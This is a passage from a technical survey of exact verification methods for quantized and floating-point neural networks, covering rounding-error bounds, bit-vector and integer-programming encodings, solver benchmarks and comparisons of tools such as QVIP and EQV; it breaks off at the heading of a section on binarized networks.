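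This check is cautious because *L* usually overstates how much the margin changes, but that caution does not cover rounding. Murray attacked an earlier certifier that uses exact arithmetic and has a formal proof of correctness. For three image classifiers, he found pairs of inputs that violate its certificates. The distances between paired inputs ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ in single precision. In float16 they ranged from 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³, still well below the distances of 0.141 to 0.3 at which the models are normally certified.

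At those normal distances, Murray found no false certificate for any test image until he altered the weights. He added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and cancelled it in the output layer. The real-valued network stayed almost the same, and accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but the rounding errors grew about a millionfold. The exact certifier still issued certificates for 9,549 of 10,000 images, and Murray found attacks on 24 of them. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the same change produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9%.

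His remedy starts from the standard model of rounding. If the exact result of one operation is *r*, the device computes

$$\hat r = r\,(1+\delta) + \eta$$

The relative error δ is at most *u* in size, which is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision and 2⁻¹¹ in float16. The absolute error η is at most *a*, a much smaller number that matters only for results very close to zero. For a sum of *n* products, apart from this small term, the error is at most $\gamma_n = (1+u)^n - 1$ times the sum of the products' absolute values, whatever the order. Each layer can magnify the error it receives and adds some of its own, which gives a bound for layer ℓ of the form

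$$D_\ell = \alpha_\ell D_{\ell-1} + \beta_\ell$$

The model is invalid if a result overflows, so Murray also requires at every layer that

$$S\,(1+\gamma_n) + a_n + b_{\max} < F_{\max} \quad\text{and}\quad M < F_{\max}$$

*S* is an upper bound on the sum of absolute products, *M* is an upper bound on the largest single product, and $b_{\max}$ is the largest absolute bias. The small term $a_n$ covers results near zero, and $F_{\max}$ is the largest finite number in the format. Both *S* and *M* depend on the previous layer's error, so the certifier alternates between checking for overflow and updating the error bound.

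The final condition uses the margin $\hat m$ that the device computes:

$$\hat m(x) - L\varepsilon - E_{\text{centre}} - E_{\text{ball}} > 0$$

The proof needs two error terms because *L* applies only to the real-valued network. It goes from the device's margin at *x* to the real-valued margin at *x*, then to the real-valued margin at a nearby input, and finally to the device's margin at that input. The first error term covers *x*, and the second covers all inputs within ε of it.

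This stricter condition certifies fewer inputs. Murray can recover some of the lost inputs by also running the network in double precision and measuring how far the single-precision values deviate. The table shows the share of test inputs certified.

| Test set | Exact arithmetic | Single precision | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
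| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| Particle collisions (HIGGS) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Characters, 62 classes (EMNIST) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| Characters, 47 classes (EMNIST) | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because rounding errors grow with the size of the input, and CIFAR-10 inputs are very large compared with the permitted change. The size of the network does not explain the loss, since the 62-class character network has the same hidden layers.

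The method certifies nothing on devices that both multiply and add in float16. For a layer with 3,072 inputs, $\gamma_n$ is about 3.5, so the error bound is several times larger than the sum could be. Accelerators that add float16 products in single precision are more relevant to compressed networks, but Murray leaves them to future work.

Even "single precision" does not fully specify the arithmetic. Murray found that TensorFlow replaces extremely small single-precision results with zero, which the standard model does not allow. He shows that a larger value of *a* covers this case.

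### Verifying the C code

Another way to specify the arithmetic is to verify the source code that will run. A C program specifies the number types and the order of operations, and the compiled program follows them if the compiler preserves them. Software verifiers such as ESBMC translate the program and the negated property into a logical formula and pass it to an SMT solver. QNNVerifier (2021), an earlier tool, also translates networks into C for this purpose.

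*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works. Its benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, consists of 912 single-precision C programs, ranging from individual functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. One of the functions is SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), which always increases over the reals. In single precision, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 gives a smaller output, 0.93749994.

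The eight verifiers had 15 minutes and 15 GB of memory per program. On average they solved 11% of the programs correctly and gave a wrong answer on 3%. CBMC gave the most correct answers, and ESBMC gave the most among the tools that gave no wrong answers.

| Programs | Number | CBMC correct | CBMC wrong | ESBMC correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 22 | 33 | 25 |
| Activation functions | 57 | 23 | 33 | 27 |
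| Single layers | 86 | 69 | 7 | 72 |
| Small artificial networks | 380 | 177 | 48 | 38 |
| Networks from the annual verification competition | 331 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

CBMC's lead may be partly luck, because it reported a violation in 426 of its 492 verdicts and about half of the programs contain one. Many of its errors were on programs that call functions such as the exponential without including their code. When Manino and colleagues supplied that code, nearly all of the wrong answers on these programs disappeared, and the number of correct answers changed little.

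Network size remains the main obstacle. ESBMC solved 16 of the 108 problems about one family of artificial networks, and ten of those 16 were about networks with only four neurons per layer.

It is also hard to know the right answer for compiled code. The original verdicts for the competition networks came from verifiers that model arithmetic over the real numbers. Manino and colleagues reran the known counterexamples on the C versions and dropped two of 208 problems because none of their counterexamples still worked. They had no comparable check for the 125 problems labelled safe, so a few of those labels could be wrong.

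The tools do not improve steadily either. The 2023 version of ESBMC gave 295 wrong answers on this benchmark, mostly because of a bug that an earlier edition had first exposed. The 2024 version gave none. In 2025 ESBMC solved 231 programs but got ten wrong, and in 2026 it solved 114 and got none wrong.

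## Encoding the network as a bit-vector formula

Software verifiers such as ESBMC derive their logical formula from a C program. A tool built for neural networks can write the formula directly from the stored weights and the rounding rules. Giacobbe and colleagues did this in 2020, in the first complete verifier for networks quantized to several bits. (Earlier work had covered 1-bit networks.)

### The formula for one neuron

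Take the two-input neuron again, with stored weights 3 and −2, stored bias 1, two fractional bits and a stored cap of 8. The encoding uses one variable for the weighted sum, one for the rescaled sum with its bias, and one for the output:

$$s = 3x_1 - 2x_2, \qquad t = 1 + \text{ashr}(s, 2), \qquad y = \text{ite}(t < 0,\; 0,\; \text{ite}(t \ge 8,\; 8,\; t))$$

Here ite(*c*, *a*, *b*) means "*a* if *c* is true, otherwise *b*", and the two nested cases make up the clamp. The operation ashr is an arithmetic right shift, which fills the vacated places with copies of the sign bit. In six bits, −5 is 111011, and shifting it by two places gives 111110, or −2. A logical shift, which fills with zeros, would give 001110, or 14. The comparisons must also be signed, because 111110 is 62 as an unsigned number, and an unsigned clamp would return the cap instead of 0.

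The input condition from the earlier specification adds 5 ≤ x₁ ≤ 7 and 1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 3. The output must be at least 0.8, which is 3.2 in stored units, so the negated output condition is y ≤ 3. Given all these constraints, a solver returns "satisfiable" and the stored inputs (5, 2) or (5, 3), the only two violations among the nine possible pairs. With the weaker requirement of 0.75, the last constraint becomes y ≤ 2, and the solver returns "unsatisfiable".

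For a whole network, the encoding repeats the three equations for every neuron and uses the outputs of one layer as the inputs of the next. The complete query is

$$\varphi(x) \;\wedge\; z = f(x) \;\wedge\; \neg\psi(z)$$

For local robustness, φ limits each pixel to a small range, and ¬ψ is true when some other label's score exceeds that of label *c*. Of the 890 neurons in the digit classifier, 784 are pixels, so the other 106 need equations. Those 106 neurons have 52,544 incoming weights, and each nonzero weight adds a multiplication to the formula.

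### From words to gates

Most bit-vector solvers use bit-blasting, which turns every bit into a Boolean variable and every operation into a circuit. They then pass the result to a SAT solver, which looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Shifting by a fixed number of places only relabels the wires. For each bit position, addition needs a full adder, a small circuit that adds three bits and outputs a sum bit and a carry.

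Multiplication needs a much larger circuit. *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (Liew, 2026) describes the standard array multiplier, which combines each bit of one number with each bit of the other in an AND gate and adds up the results in a grid of full adders. Multiplying two 6-bit numbers takes 36 AND gates, and multiplying two 23-bit numbers takes 529.

SAT solvers are notoriously bad at reasoning about such circuits. Liew cites a recent comparison on multiplier problems in which the modern solver Kissat did no better than the twenty-year-old MiniSat. He also proves that, for one basic law, better search strategies cannot fix this. When a standard SAT solver answers "unsatisfiable", it has implicitly built a proof out of simple steps called resolution. For the law (xy)z = x(yz) on *n*-bit numbers, any such proof has a size of at least

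$$2^{\Omega\left((n/\log n)^{1/4}\right)}$$

where Ω hides a constant factor. This grows faster than any power of *n*.

The theorem is about products of unknown numbers, but a network's weights are known. An AND gate with a known input either passes the other bit on or outputs 0, so 3x reduces to x + 2x, a single addition. After this simplification, the formula for a network consists mostly of additions and clamps, so the theorem doesn't explain why it is difficult to solve. The length of the sums seems to be a large part of the reason.

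### Balanced sums

A device usually adds products to its accumulator one at a time. An encoding that copies this order produces a long chain, in which the first of 784 products passes through 783 additions. Giacobbe and colleagues instead split the sum into two halves, split each half again, and so on. This balanced layout still has 783 additions, but no product passes through more than 10 of them.

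Both layouts give the same total unless the accumulator saturates, in which case the balanced layout could describe the wrong function. Giacobbe and colleagues make their variables wide enough to prevent overflow.

They ran both layouts on the 890-neuron digit classifier with a limit of 16 hours per image. Only one of the four SMT solvers they tried, Boolector, could handle even the 6-bit network. Z3 and Yices2 ran out of time on it, and CVC4 ran out of memory. Boolector's median times were:

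| Layout | 6 bits | 7 bits | 8 bits | 9 bits | 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 3 h 25 min | timeout | timeout | timeout | timeout |
| Balanced | 18 min | 1 h 29 min | 3 h 41 min | 5 h 34 min | 8 h 58 min |

Reordering the additions made the 6-bit case about 11 times faster and made the other widths feasible to verify. Giacobbe and colleagues report the speed-up but do not explain it. A plausible reason is that the solver can derive facts about the total through a few levels of partial sums instead of hundreds of steps.

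The time still grew about 30-fold from 6 to 10 bits, or a little more than twofold per bit on average. On a larger image classifier with 2,238 neurons, the solver proved 99% of the tested images robust at 6 bits, in a median time of 3 hours 39 minutes, but timed out on every image from 7 bits upwards. Reluplex, the real-valued verifier, also failed on this network, reporting numerical instability.

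### Three ways to shrink the formula

A year later, Henzinger and colleagues, who also proved that the problem is PSPACE-hard, made the formula much easier to solve. Two of their three reductions start from interval bounds on every neuron, which take little time to compute. Intervals are crude, but the clamp limits how far their errors can grow from layer to layer. (Their arithmetic adds the bias before the shift, whereas the formula above adds it afterwards.)

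The first reduction removes branches of the clamp that the neuron can never take. Suppose the value before clamping lies between *l* and *u*, and the cap is *M*.

| What the bounds show | What replaces the clamp |
|---|---|
| u ≤ 0 | the constant 0 |
| l ≥ M | the constant M |
| l ≥ 0 and u ≤ M | t itself |
| u ≤ M only | max(0, t) |
| l ≥ 0 only | min(M, t) |
| none of these | the full clamp |

In the small neuron, the value before clamping lies in [3, 5] and the cap is 8, so the third row applies and both if-then-else cases disappear. A neuron that becomes a constant simplifies the formula even more, because all its multiplications in the next layer become constants too. The paper misprints the third condition as u ≥ 0 and l ≤ M, which also covers neurons that still need clamping, so using it would make the verifier unsound.

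The second reduction gives each variable only as many bits as it needs. A sum of *n* products of *k*-bit numbers always fits into

$$b_{\text{naive}} = 2k + \log_2 n + 1$$

bits, rounded up. For 6-bit values and 784 inputs, this is 12 + 9.6 + 1, so 23 bits. If interval bounds [*l*, *u*] are known, the width can be

$$b_{\text{minimal}} = 1 + \log_2\big(\max(|l|, |u|) + 1\big)$$

Suppose the bounds on the sum are −1500 and 2000. Then 12 bits are enough, because 1 + log₂ 2001 is just under 12. The 783 additions of a first-layer neuron now need about 9,400 full adders instead of about 18,000. Some partial sums may overflow 12 bits, but with wraparound arithmetic the total is still correct.

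The third reduction reuses multiplications. Each neuron's value goes to every neuron in the next layer, and coarsely quantized weights are often equal. Related weights can share work too. If the formula already contains 3x, then 6x is 3x shifted left by one bit. Henzinger and colleagues sort a neuron's outgoing weights by absolute value and process them in order. A weight of 0 or 1 needs no multiplication. If a weight equals an earlier one, they reuse the earlier product. They negate that product if the weight is the negative of the earlier one, and shift it if the weight is the earlier one times a power of two. For the weights 0, 1, 3, −3, 5, 6 and 12, only 3x and 5x need to be multiplied out.

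Repeated weights are common at low precision. Each pixel of the digit classifier has 64 outgoing weights, which form 2,016 pairs. If 6-bit weights were drawn uniformly at random from their 64 possible values, about 30 of those pairs would match on average.

### How much the reductions helped

Henzinger and colleagues tested the three reductions on a 6-bit digit classifier with the same layer sizes as before (52,650 parameters, including biases). As a baseline, they ran Boolector using the balanced layout with each of two SAT solvers, the older Lingeling and the newer CaDiCaL. They used CaDiCaL for their own method. The table shows the share of images for which each version finished with a proof or a counterexample.

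| Images | Largest change per pixel | Baseline, Lingeling | Baseline, CaDiCaL | With reductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1 | 63.6% | 92.9% | 100% |
| Digits | 2 | 0% | 20.2% | 94.9% |
| Digits | 3 | 0% | 2.1% | 74.0% |
| Digits | 4 | 0% | 1.0% | 55.7% |
| Clothing | 1 | 2.3% | 50.6% | 87.4% |
| Clothing | 2 | 0% | 7.8% | 81.1% |
| Clothing | 3 | 0% | 2.3% | 62.8% |
| Clothing | 4 | 0% | 0% | 40.9% |

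The 100% in the first row is 99 of 99 images. The median time per solved digit image fell to 5, from 8,803 with Lingeling and 2,798 with CaDiCaL. The paper gives no unit for these times, but its mean of 90 matches its total of 7.9 hours for 318 solved images only if the unit is seconds.

The newer SAT solver accounts for about a factor of three in the paper's reported speed-up of three orders of magnitude. With the same solver, the median runtimes differ by a factor of about 560. But the baseline's median excludes the images on which it timed out, so the real speed-up is probably larger.

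To find out which reduction was responsible, Henzinger and colleagues switched off one part at a time and repeated the test on the digits.

| Version | Images solved, of 391 | Total time on solved images |
|---|---|---|
| All reductions | 318 | 7.9 h |
| Without reuse of multiplications | 316 | 7.7 h |
| Without minimal widths | 315 | 5.1 h |
| Without branch removal | 88 | 83.2 h |
| Without interval bounds | 107 | 126.0 h |

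Branch removal accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The baseline with CaDiCaL solved 115 of these images, more than the version that used narrower variables and shared products without branch removal. On this test, those two reductions did not help by themselves and may have slowed the solver down.

Henzinger and colleagues suspect that this has to do with how Boolector works. It first tries a quick local search, which changes variables one after another to look for a solution, and bit-blasts the formula only if that fails. Shared products tie variables together, which makes the local search harder. This can only be part of the explanation, because local search never proves that a formula is unsatisfiable.

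The importance of branch removal also helps explain why larger input changes are so much harder to verify. When each pixel can vary more, the intervals widen and fewer neurons stay clearly on one side of the clamp, so fewer branches can be removed. The solver may have to explore both sides of each remaining branch.

### A common language for fixed-point arithmetic

Each of these tools defined its own version of fixed-point arithmetic, which makes it hard to compare tools or share test problems. *An SMT Theory of Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (Baranowski, He and colleagues, 2020) proposed a common definition modelled on the one SMT solvers already had for floating point. A user declares a signed or unsigned type with a given number of total bits and fractional bits. Multiplication and division take a rounding mode (up or down) and an overflow mode (saturate or wrap around). Addition and subtraction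 take only an overflow mode, because they never lose fractional digits.

The definition also requires rounding before overflow handling. For example, an unsigned format with 3 bits, 2 of them fractional, has a largest value of 1.75. A result of 1.875 rounds up to 2, which wraps around to 0. If overflow were handled first, 1.875 would stay unchanged because it is below 2, and rounding would then produce 2, which the format cannot represent.

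The theory has no mode for rounding to the nearest value, although the phone and microcontroller libraries described earlier round that way. A user would have to build this mode from other operations, for example by adding half a step in a wider format and then rounding down.

Baranowski and colleagues wrote two translations for existing solvers, one into bit-vectors and one into real arithmetic. They compared them on 218 problems adapted from floating-point benchmarks, each in four combinations of rounding and overflow. The bit-vector version usually solved more problems, especially with wraparound, which adds almost no work because it only requires keeping the lowest bits. The real-arithmetic version handles wraparound with a remainder operation, which led to more timeouts.

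Baranowski and colleagues also verified two very small 8-bit networks. One steers a cart to keep a pole on top of it upright. They divided the possible cart positions and pole angles into 64 tiles and used the solver to check, for each tile, whether the network could ever output "left" and whether it could ever output "right". The resulting map of where the decision is certain showed that the network relies mainly on the angle and treats left and right differently, even though the task is symmetric. The other network, with layers of 6, 16 and 1 neurons, predicts mathematics scores. For some hypothetical student, the predicted score is 11.5 points lower if the student is female, and the solver proved that a gap of 11.75 points is impossible.

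*QNNVerifier* (2021) instead represents the network as C code first. It accepts any fixed-point precision, but the whole network has to use the same one. It replaces curved activation functions with lookup tables, which a solver can handle more easily.

### Solvers since 2021

Boolector is no longer the leading bit-vector solver. Two of its developers, Niemetz and Preiner, now work on Bitwuzla. According to SMT-COMP's *Competition results for the QF_BV logic in the Single Query Track* (2025), Bitwuzla solved 10,498 of 10,703 bit-vector formulas within 20 minutes each, and a variant, Bitwuzla-MachBV, solved 10,523. Yices2, which had failed on the smallest digit classifier in 2020, solved 10,491. The competition used bit-vector formulas of all kinds, so the scores do not measure how well the solvers would do on the network formulas of 2020 and 2021.

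More processors help somewhat. In SMT-COMP's *Competition results for the QF_BV logic in the Parallel Track* (2025), the best parallel solver solved 27 of 46 formulas, while ordinary Bitwuzla solved 21. The parallel solver used about 47 seconds of processor time per second of elapsed time.

The basic technique has changed less than the solver rankings. In *Bit-Precise Interpolation in Bitwuzla*, Niemetz and Preiner still describe bit-blasting as the solver's main procedure for bit-vectors. *Scalable Bit-Blasting with Abstractions* (2024) adds a way to postpone the most computationally demanding part. Bitwuzla starts with a simplified version of an arithmetic operation and adds facts about the real operation only when a proposed solution is inconsistent with that operation. The paper reports that bit-blasting can have difficulty at widths as low as 32 bits. The sums in the digit classifier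 need at most 23 bits, so a network of that kind may benefit less from this method.

*PolySAT* (2024), an extension of Z3, solves constraints over whole words using intervals and linear approximations. It is designed for large bit-vectors, where bit-blasting scales badly.

For low-bit formats that involve floating point, a different encoding can matter more than a better solver. *Deciding Scale Placement in MXFP4 Dot Products with Integer Arithmetic* (2026) studies sums of products of 4-bit floating-point numbers, computed in single precision. It encodes each question twice, first in the solvers' floating-point theory and then as linear integer constraints.

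| Products in the sum | Integers, cvc5 | Floating point, cvc5 | Floating point, Bitwuzla |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.46 s | over 1 h | 14 s |
| 4 | 0.89 s | over 1 h | 499 s |
| 8 | 4.78 s | not run | at least 69,238 s |

Bitwuzla needed more than 19 hours of processor time for a sum of eight products, while a layer of the digit classifier sums 784. The solver cvc5, the successor to CVC4, solved the two smaller problems in under a second with integers but could not solve them within an hour in floating point, so for cvc5 the difference came from the encoding alone.

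## Encoding the network as an integer program

An integer linear program can express weighted sums directly, but rounding and clamping take more work because linear inequalities have no operation for either. Three research groups published solutions in 2022 and 2023, all using the commercial solver Gurobi.

### Rounding as two inequalities

Suppose the weighted sum is 21 and the requantization factor is 1/8. The exact result is *v* = 2.625, which rounds to 3. The program uses an integer variable *y* for the rounded value and requires

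$$v - \tfrac12 + \varepsilon \;\le\; y \;\le\; v + \tfrac12$$

With ε = 1/16, *y* must lie between 2.1875 and 3.125, and 3 is the only whole number in that range.

The margin ε is needed to handle ties. A sum of 20 gives 2.5, and without the margin both 2 and 3 would satisfy the inequalities. The solver could then choose whichever value violates the property and return a counterexample that never occurs on the device. A strict inequality, *y* > *v* − 1/2, would prevent this, but Gurobi accepts only non-strict inequalities, so the encoding uses ε instead.

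A margin that is too large is more dangerous than no margin. All values of *v* are multiples of 1/8, so the largest one that should still round to 2 is 2.375, from a sum of 19. With ε = 1/8, *y* must lie between 2 and 2.875, which allows 2. With ε = 0.15, the lower limit rises to 2.025 and no whole number lies in the range. The program then has no solution for any input that produces this sum, so the solver may declare a property proved even though one of those inputs violates it. Any positive margin up to 1/8 is therefore safe here.

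If the factor is an arbitrary decimal, the grid is finer. With a factor of 0.123, every value is a multiple of 0.001, so a margin of 0.001 is always safe. A sum of 313 gives 38.499 and requires a margin that small. But if interval bounds show that the sum stays between 0 and 60, the closest value below a tie is 0.492, so a margin of 0.008 is safe. Huang and colleagues likewise choose ε according to the factor. In practice the grid can be extremely fine. A factor near 0.001 in single precision is a multiple of 2⁻³³, so a value can come within about 10⁻¹⁰ of a tie, which is less than the constraint error that integer-programming solvers usually tolerate.

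Many devices rescale with a right shift, which rounds down. Mistry, Saha and Biswas (2022), in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, proved that for a shift by F places the inequalities

$$v - c \;\le\; y \;\le\; v, \qquad 1 - 2^{-F} \le c < 1$$

leave exactly one possible value for *y*. For B-bit numbers they recommend *c* = 1 − 2^(−2B), which is safe for every shift in the network.

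For a power of two, one can also multiply out the fractions. The two-input neuron from earlier divides its sum *s* by 4 and rounds down to *r*, which is the same as 4*r* ≤ *s* ≤ 4*r* + 3. Its clamp never takes effect on the inputs in question, so the search for an output below 0.8 becomes

$$5 \le x_1 \le 7,\quad 1 \le x_2 \le 3,\quad s = 3x_1 - 2x_2,\quad 4r \le s \le 4r+3,\quad y = r + 1,\quad y \le 3$$

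The solutions are the stored inputs (5, 2) and (5, 3), as in the bit-vector version. For the weaker requirement of 0.75, the last constraint is *y* ≤ 2. Then *r* is at most 1 and *s* at most 7, but the input limits force *s* to be at least 9, so there is no solution.

That last argument would also work if the variables could be fractions. Solvers use this by first dropping the whole-number requirement, which leaves a linear program they can solve quickly. If this relaxed problem has no solution, neither does the original, and the property is proved. Otherwise the solver splits the problem into cases, such as *r* ≤ 1 and *r* ≥ 2, and relaxes each in turn.

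### Clamping as a choice between cases

A ReLU, z = max(t, 0), needs a variable *b* that is either 0 or 1 and a large constant M:

$$z \ge t, \qquad z \ge 0, \qquad z \le t + M(1-b), \qquad z \le M b$$

If *b* = 1, the first and third inequalities force *z* = *t*. If *b* = 0, the second and fourth force *z* = 0. A cap works the same way with a second 0-1 variable, so a full clamp needs two such variables.

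M must be at least as large as the largest absolute value *t* can take, or the integer program will exclude real behaviour. But a needlessly large M makes the relaxed problem almost useless. Suppose *t* = −4, so that the true output is 0. With M = 1000, the relaxed problem allows *b* = 0.498 and *z* = 498. If interval bounds show that *t* stays between −8 and 8, M = 8 is enough, and *z* can be at most 2. If the bounds show that *t* never changes sign, *b* is unnecessary. Mistry and colleagues also describe an alternative, available in some solvers, that states "if *b* = 1, then *z* = *t*" directly and needs no M.

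*QVIP* handles rounding and clamping in one step, by giving every possible output value its own 0-1 variable. For a 6-bit neuron with outputs from 0 to 63, the constraints are

$$\sum_{k=0}^{63} d_k = 1, \qquad y = \sum_{k=0}^{63} k\, d_k, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{63} \ell_k d_k \;\le\; v \;<\; \sum_{k=0}^{63} u_k d_k$$

The limits ℓ and *u* are *k* − 1/2 and *k* + 1/2, except that the lowest output has no lower limit and the highest has no upper limit. Exactly one variable is 1, and it selects the step on which *v* lies. Each neuron needs only four constraints but 64 variables, or 256 at 8 bits. Interval bounds can remove many of these variables. In the paper's worked example, one neuron's output can only lie between 0 and 8, so 9 variables remain.

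A binary code would need far fewer 0-1 variables. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use one in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, numbering the steps in binary so that 6 variables can select one of 64. They designed this for special-purpose hardware on which 0-1 variables are scarce. Their test on a digit classifier used ordinary ReLUs without rounding, so it does not show whether the code would speed up the verification of quantized networks.

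Huang and colleagues avoid one variable per value altogether. They use the two rounding inequalities and spend 0-1 variables only on the clamp.

### Speed compared with bit-vectors

*QVIP* compared its encoding with the improved bit-vector verifier of Henzinger and colleagues on 6-bit networks, giving each tool one thread and two hours per image. The table shows the share of images each tool settled.

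| Network | Largest change per pixel | Bit-vectors | Integer program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 64 hidden neurons | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Digits, 64 hidden neurons | 4 | 54.6% | 100% |
| Digits, 100 hidden neurons | 1 | 83.7% | 100% |
| Digits, 100 hidden neurons | 4 | 0% | 80.8% |
| Digits, 64 + 32 hidden neurons | 1 | 42% | 98% |
| Digits, 64 + 32 hidden neurons | 4 | 0% | 20.4% |
| Clothing, 64 hidden neurons | 1 | 87.4% | 100% |
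| Clothing, 64 hidden neurons | 4 | 40.9% | 97.7% |

On images that both tools settled, the integer program was often more than a hundred times faster. The paper suggests that the many if-then-else cases in the bit-vector formula slow its solver down. Adding a second hidden layer of only 32 neurons made the problem much harder for both tools. With 28 threads, the integer program settled only 24.5% of the images in the hardest row.

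Mistry and colleagues also ran their encoding on 6-bit networks from Henzinger and colleagues. It settled all 800 digit and clothing images within three minutes each, while the bit-vector verifier timed out on 288. This result is hard to reconcile with *QVIP*, which failed on one of the clothing images even after 24 hours. The results may differ because Mistry and colleagues used two fractional bits for every value, apparently including the pixels, whereas *QVIP* kept the pixels at 8 bits.

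Their larger tests used four 8-bit digit classifiers, two of which had two hidden layers of 256 neurons each. Using one thread, the solver settled 290 of 315 problems within the time limit (a minute for the smallest network and an hour for the others). With eight threads, it settled all of them. The bit-vector translation of Baranowski and colleagues settled none. The pixels in these tests also seem to have been coarse, since four fractional bits allow only 17 values from 0 to 1, compared with the usual 256 grey levels.

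Higher precision slows an integer program much less than it slows a bit-vector solver. In Giacobbe and colleagues' tests, the bit-vector solver's time roughly doubled with each added bit. In Mistry and colleagues' tests, the integer program's run time stayed fairly steady as bits were added. Gurobi stores every variable as a 64-bit floating-point number, so a wider format changes only the variable's bounds.

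In *QVIP*, the 8- and 10-bit networks were even easier to verify. For the network with 64 and 32 hidden neurons and changes of up to 6 grey levels, the tool settled 26% of images at 4 bits, 4% at 6 bits, and all of them at 8 and 10 bits, in about a second each. The 8- and 10-bit networks were also more robust, which probably explains much of the difference. Verification is hardest when the permitted change is close to the largest that leaves an image's classification the same, and 6 grey levels may have been well below that limit for these networks.

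Integer programs did not always outperform bit-vector solvers. Mistry and colleagues checked four properties on each network in ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Their encoding was 2.5 times faster on average on the problems it finished, but it timed out on 40 problems, or 20 with eight threads, while the bit-vector solver timed out on only 5. They suspect that Gurobi got stuck in unpromising parts of the search.

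### Trying the easier methods first

The first two encodings cover only fixed-point formats. Huang and colleagues wrote theirs for the networks that PyTorch produces, with arbitrary scales and zero points. Their encoding adds the bias after rescaling and rounds ties upwards, so an implementation that does either differently needs a modified encoding.

The EQV tool starts the integer program only if a search for counterexamples and a computation of bounds have not settled the case. The search follows gradients, but rounding has zero slope, so EQV uses the rounded values when it runs the network and computes the gradient as if rounding had a slope of 1.

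If the search finds nothing, EQV computes bounds for every neuron with Marabou, a verifier for real-valued networks. Marabou supports ReLUs, and two of them can form a clamp. To account for rounding, EQV widens the bounds by half a step. Even if the bounds don't prove the property, they tighten the integer program.

The next table shows how much each part contributed on an 8-bit digit classifier with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each. It gives the number of images, out of 100, that remained undecided after five minutes.

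| Largest change per pixel | Integer program alone | With bounds | With bounds and gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67 | 11 | 10 |
| 8 | 99 | 62 | 55 |
| 12 | 99 | 99 | 77 |
| 16 | 99 | 99 | 50 |

For small changes to the image, the bounds alone usually prove the property. For medium changes they often can't, but they make the integer program easier to solve. For large changes the bounds are too loose to help, but counterexamples are common, so the gradient search settles many images by finding one. The hardest problems are in between, where an image is barely robust or barely attackable.

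With 30 minutes per image, the share that EQV left undecided was:

| Network | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-100-10 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| 784-256-256-10 | 8% | 51% | 72% | 49% |
| 784-512-512-10 | 11% | 82% | 92% | 78% |
| Small convolutional network | 0% | 1% | 3% | 0% |

On the 784-512-512-10 network, EQV proved 88% of the images robust to changes of up to 4 grey levels, 16% at 8 levels, 1% at 12 and none at 16. Extending the time limit from 5 to 30 minutes only reduced the share of undecided images from 15% to 11% at 4 levels and from 87% to 82% at 8. Solving the integer program and computing the bounds on 20 threads improved the results by less than 10%.

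Huang and colleagues also compared EQV with the QVIP tool. On a network with 100 hidden neurons and changes of up to 4 levels, QVIP timed out on 30 of 100 images, whereas their integer program settled all of them even without the other two methods. They warn that this comparison is only for reference. QVIP does not support PyTorch's scheme, so the two tools verified networks with the same layers but different weights and arithmetic. The weights can matter a great deal. In its own paper, QVIP settled every image for an 8-bit network with the same layers and permitted change, in 0.26 seconds on average.

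### Robustness before and after quantization

Huang and colleagues verified four of their networks both before and after quantization. The real-valued versions resisted small changes better, and the quantized versions resisted large changes better. However, an image counted as resistant if EQV found no counterexample, even when EQV could not decide the case. More cases stayed undecided for the quantized networks, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that these are harder to verify. Some of the quantized networks' apparent advantage at large changes may therefore be due to counterexamples that EQV did not find.

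### When to prefer which encoding

An integer program is usually the better choice for a network with long weighted sums, ReLUs and saturating arithmetic, especially at 8 bits or more. The property must also be linear, as local robustness is.

Bit-vectors are better suited to hardware that wraps around on overflow, because an integer program needs an extra variable for each sum to count how often it has wrapped. They can also express products of two unknown values and conditions on individual bits. A bit-vector solver is exact, while Gurobi computes in floating point and accepts small violations of its constraints. For small, deep networks like those of ACAS Xu, both are worth trying.

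### The largest network so far

The 784-512-512-10 digit classifier, with 1,024 hidden neurons and 668,672 weights, appears to be the largest 8-bit network on which an exact, bit-precise verifier has settled robustness questions. The image classifier that Giacobbe and colleagues verified in 2020 has more neurons when inputs are counted (2,238 compared with 1,818), but their method could handle it only at 6 bits.

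*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead checks whether an attacker can change a network's prediction by flipping bits in the device's memory. Flipping the sign bit of an 8-bit weight, for example, turns 85 into −43. Like EQV, the tool computes bounds first and uses a mixed-integer program for the remaining cases. Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested it on larger networks, with up to 5,120 hidden neurons. But only the stored weights and biases are quantized. The network converts them back to floating point before computing, so the verifier does not have to model rounding or clamping between layers.

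Exact verification of integer networks does not seem to have advanced much beyond EQV since then. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, still list QVIP and EQV as the recent exact methods based on integer programs, and write that exact methods "struggle to scale".

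## Binarized networks and counting the inputs that fail

The exact methods described so far are difficult to apply to 8-bit networks of about a thousand hidden neurons. In a binarized network, the narrowest format, every weight and activation is −1 or +1. It needs no multiplications and no rescaling between layers. A verifier can turn such a network into a purely Boolean formula, which it can also use to estimate how many inputs violate a property.

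### A neuron that counts agreements

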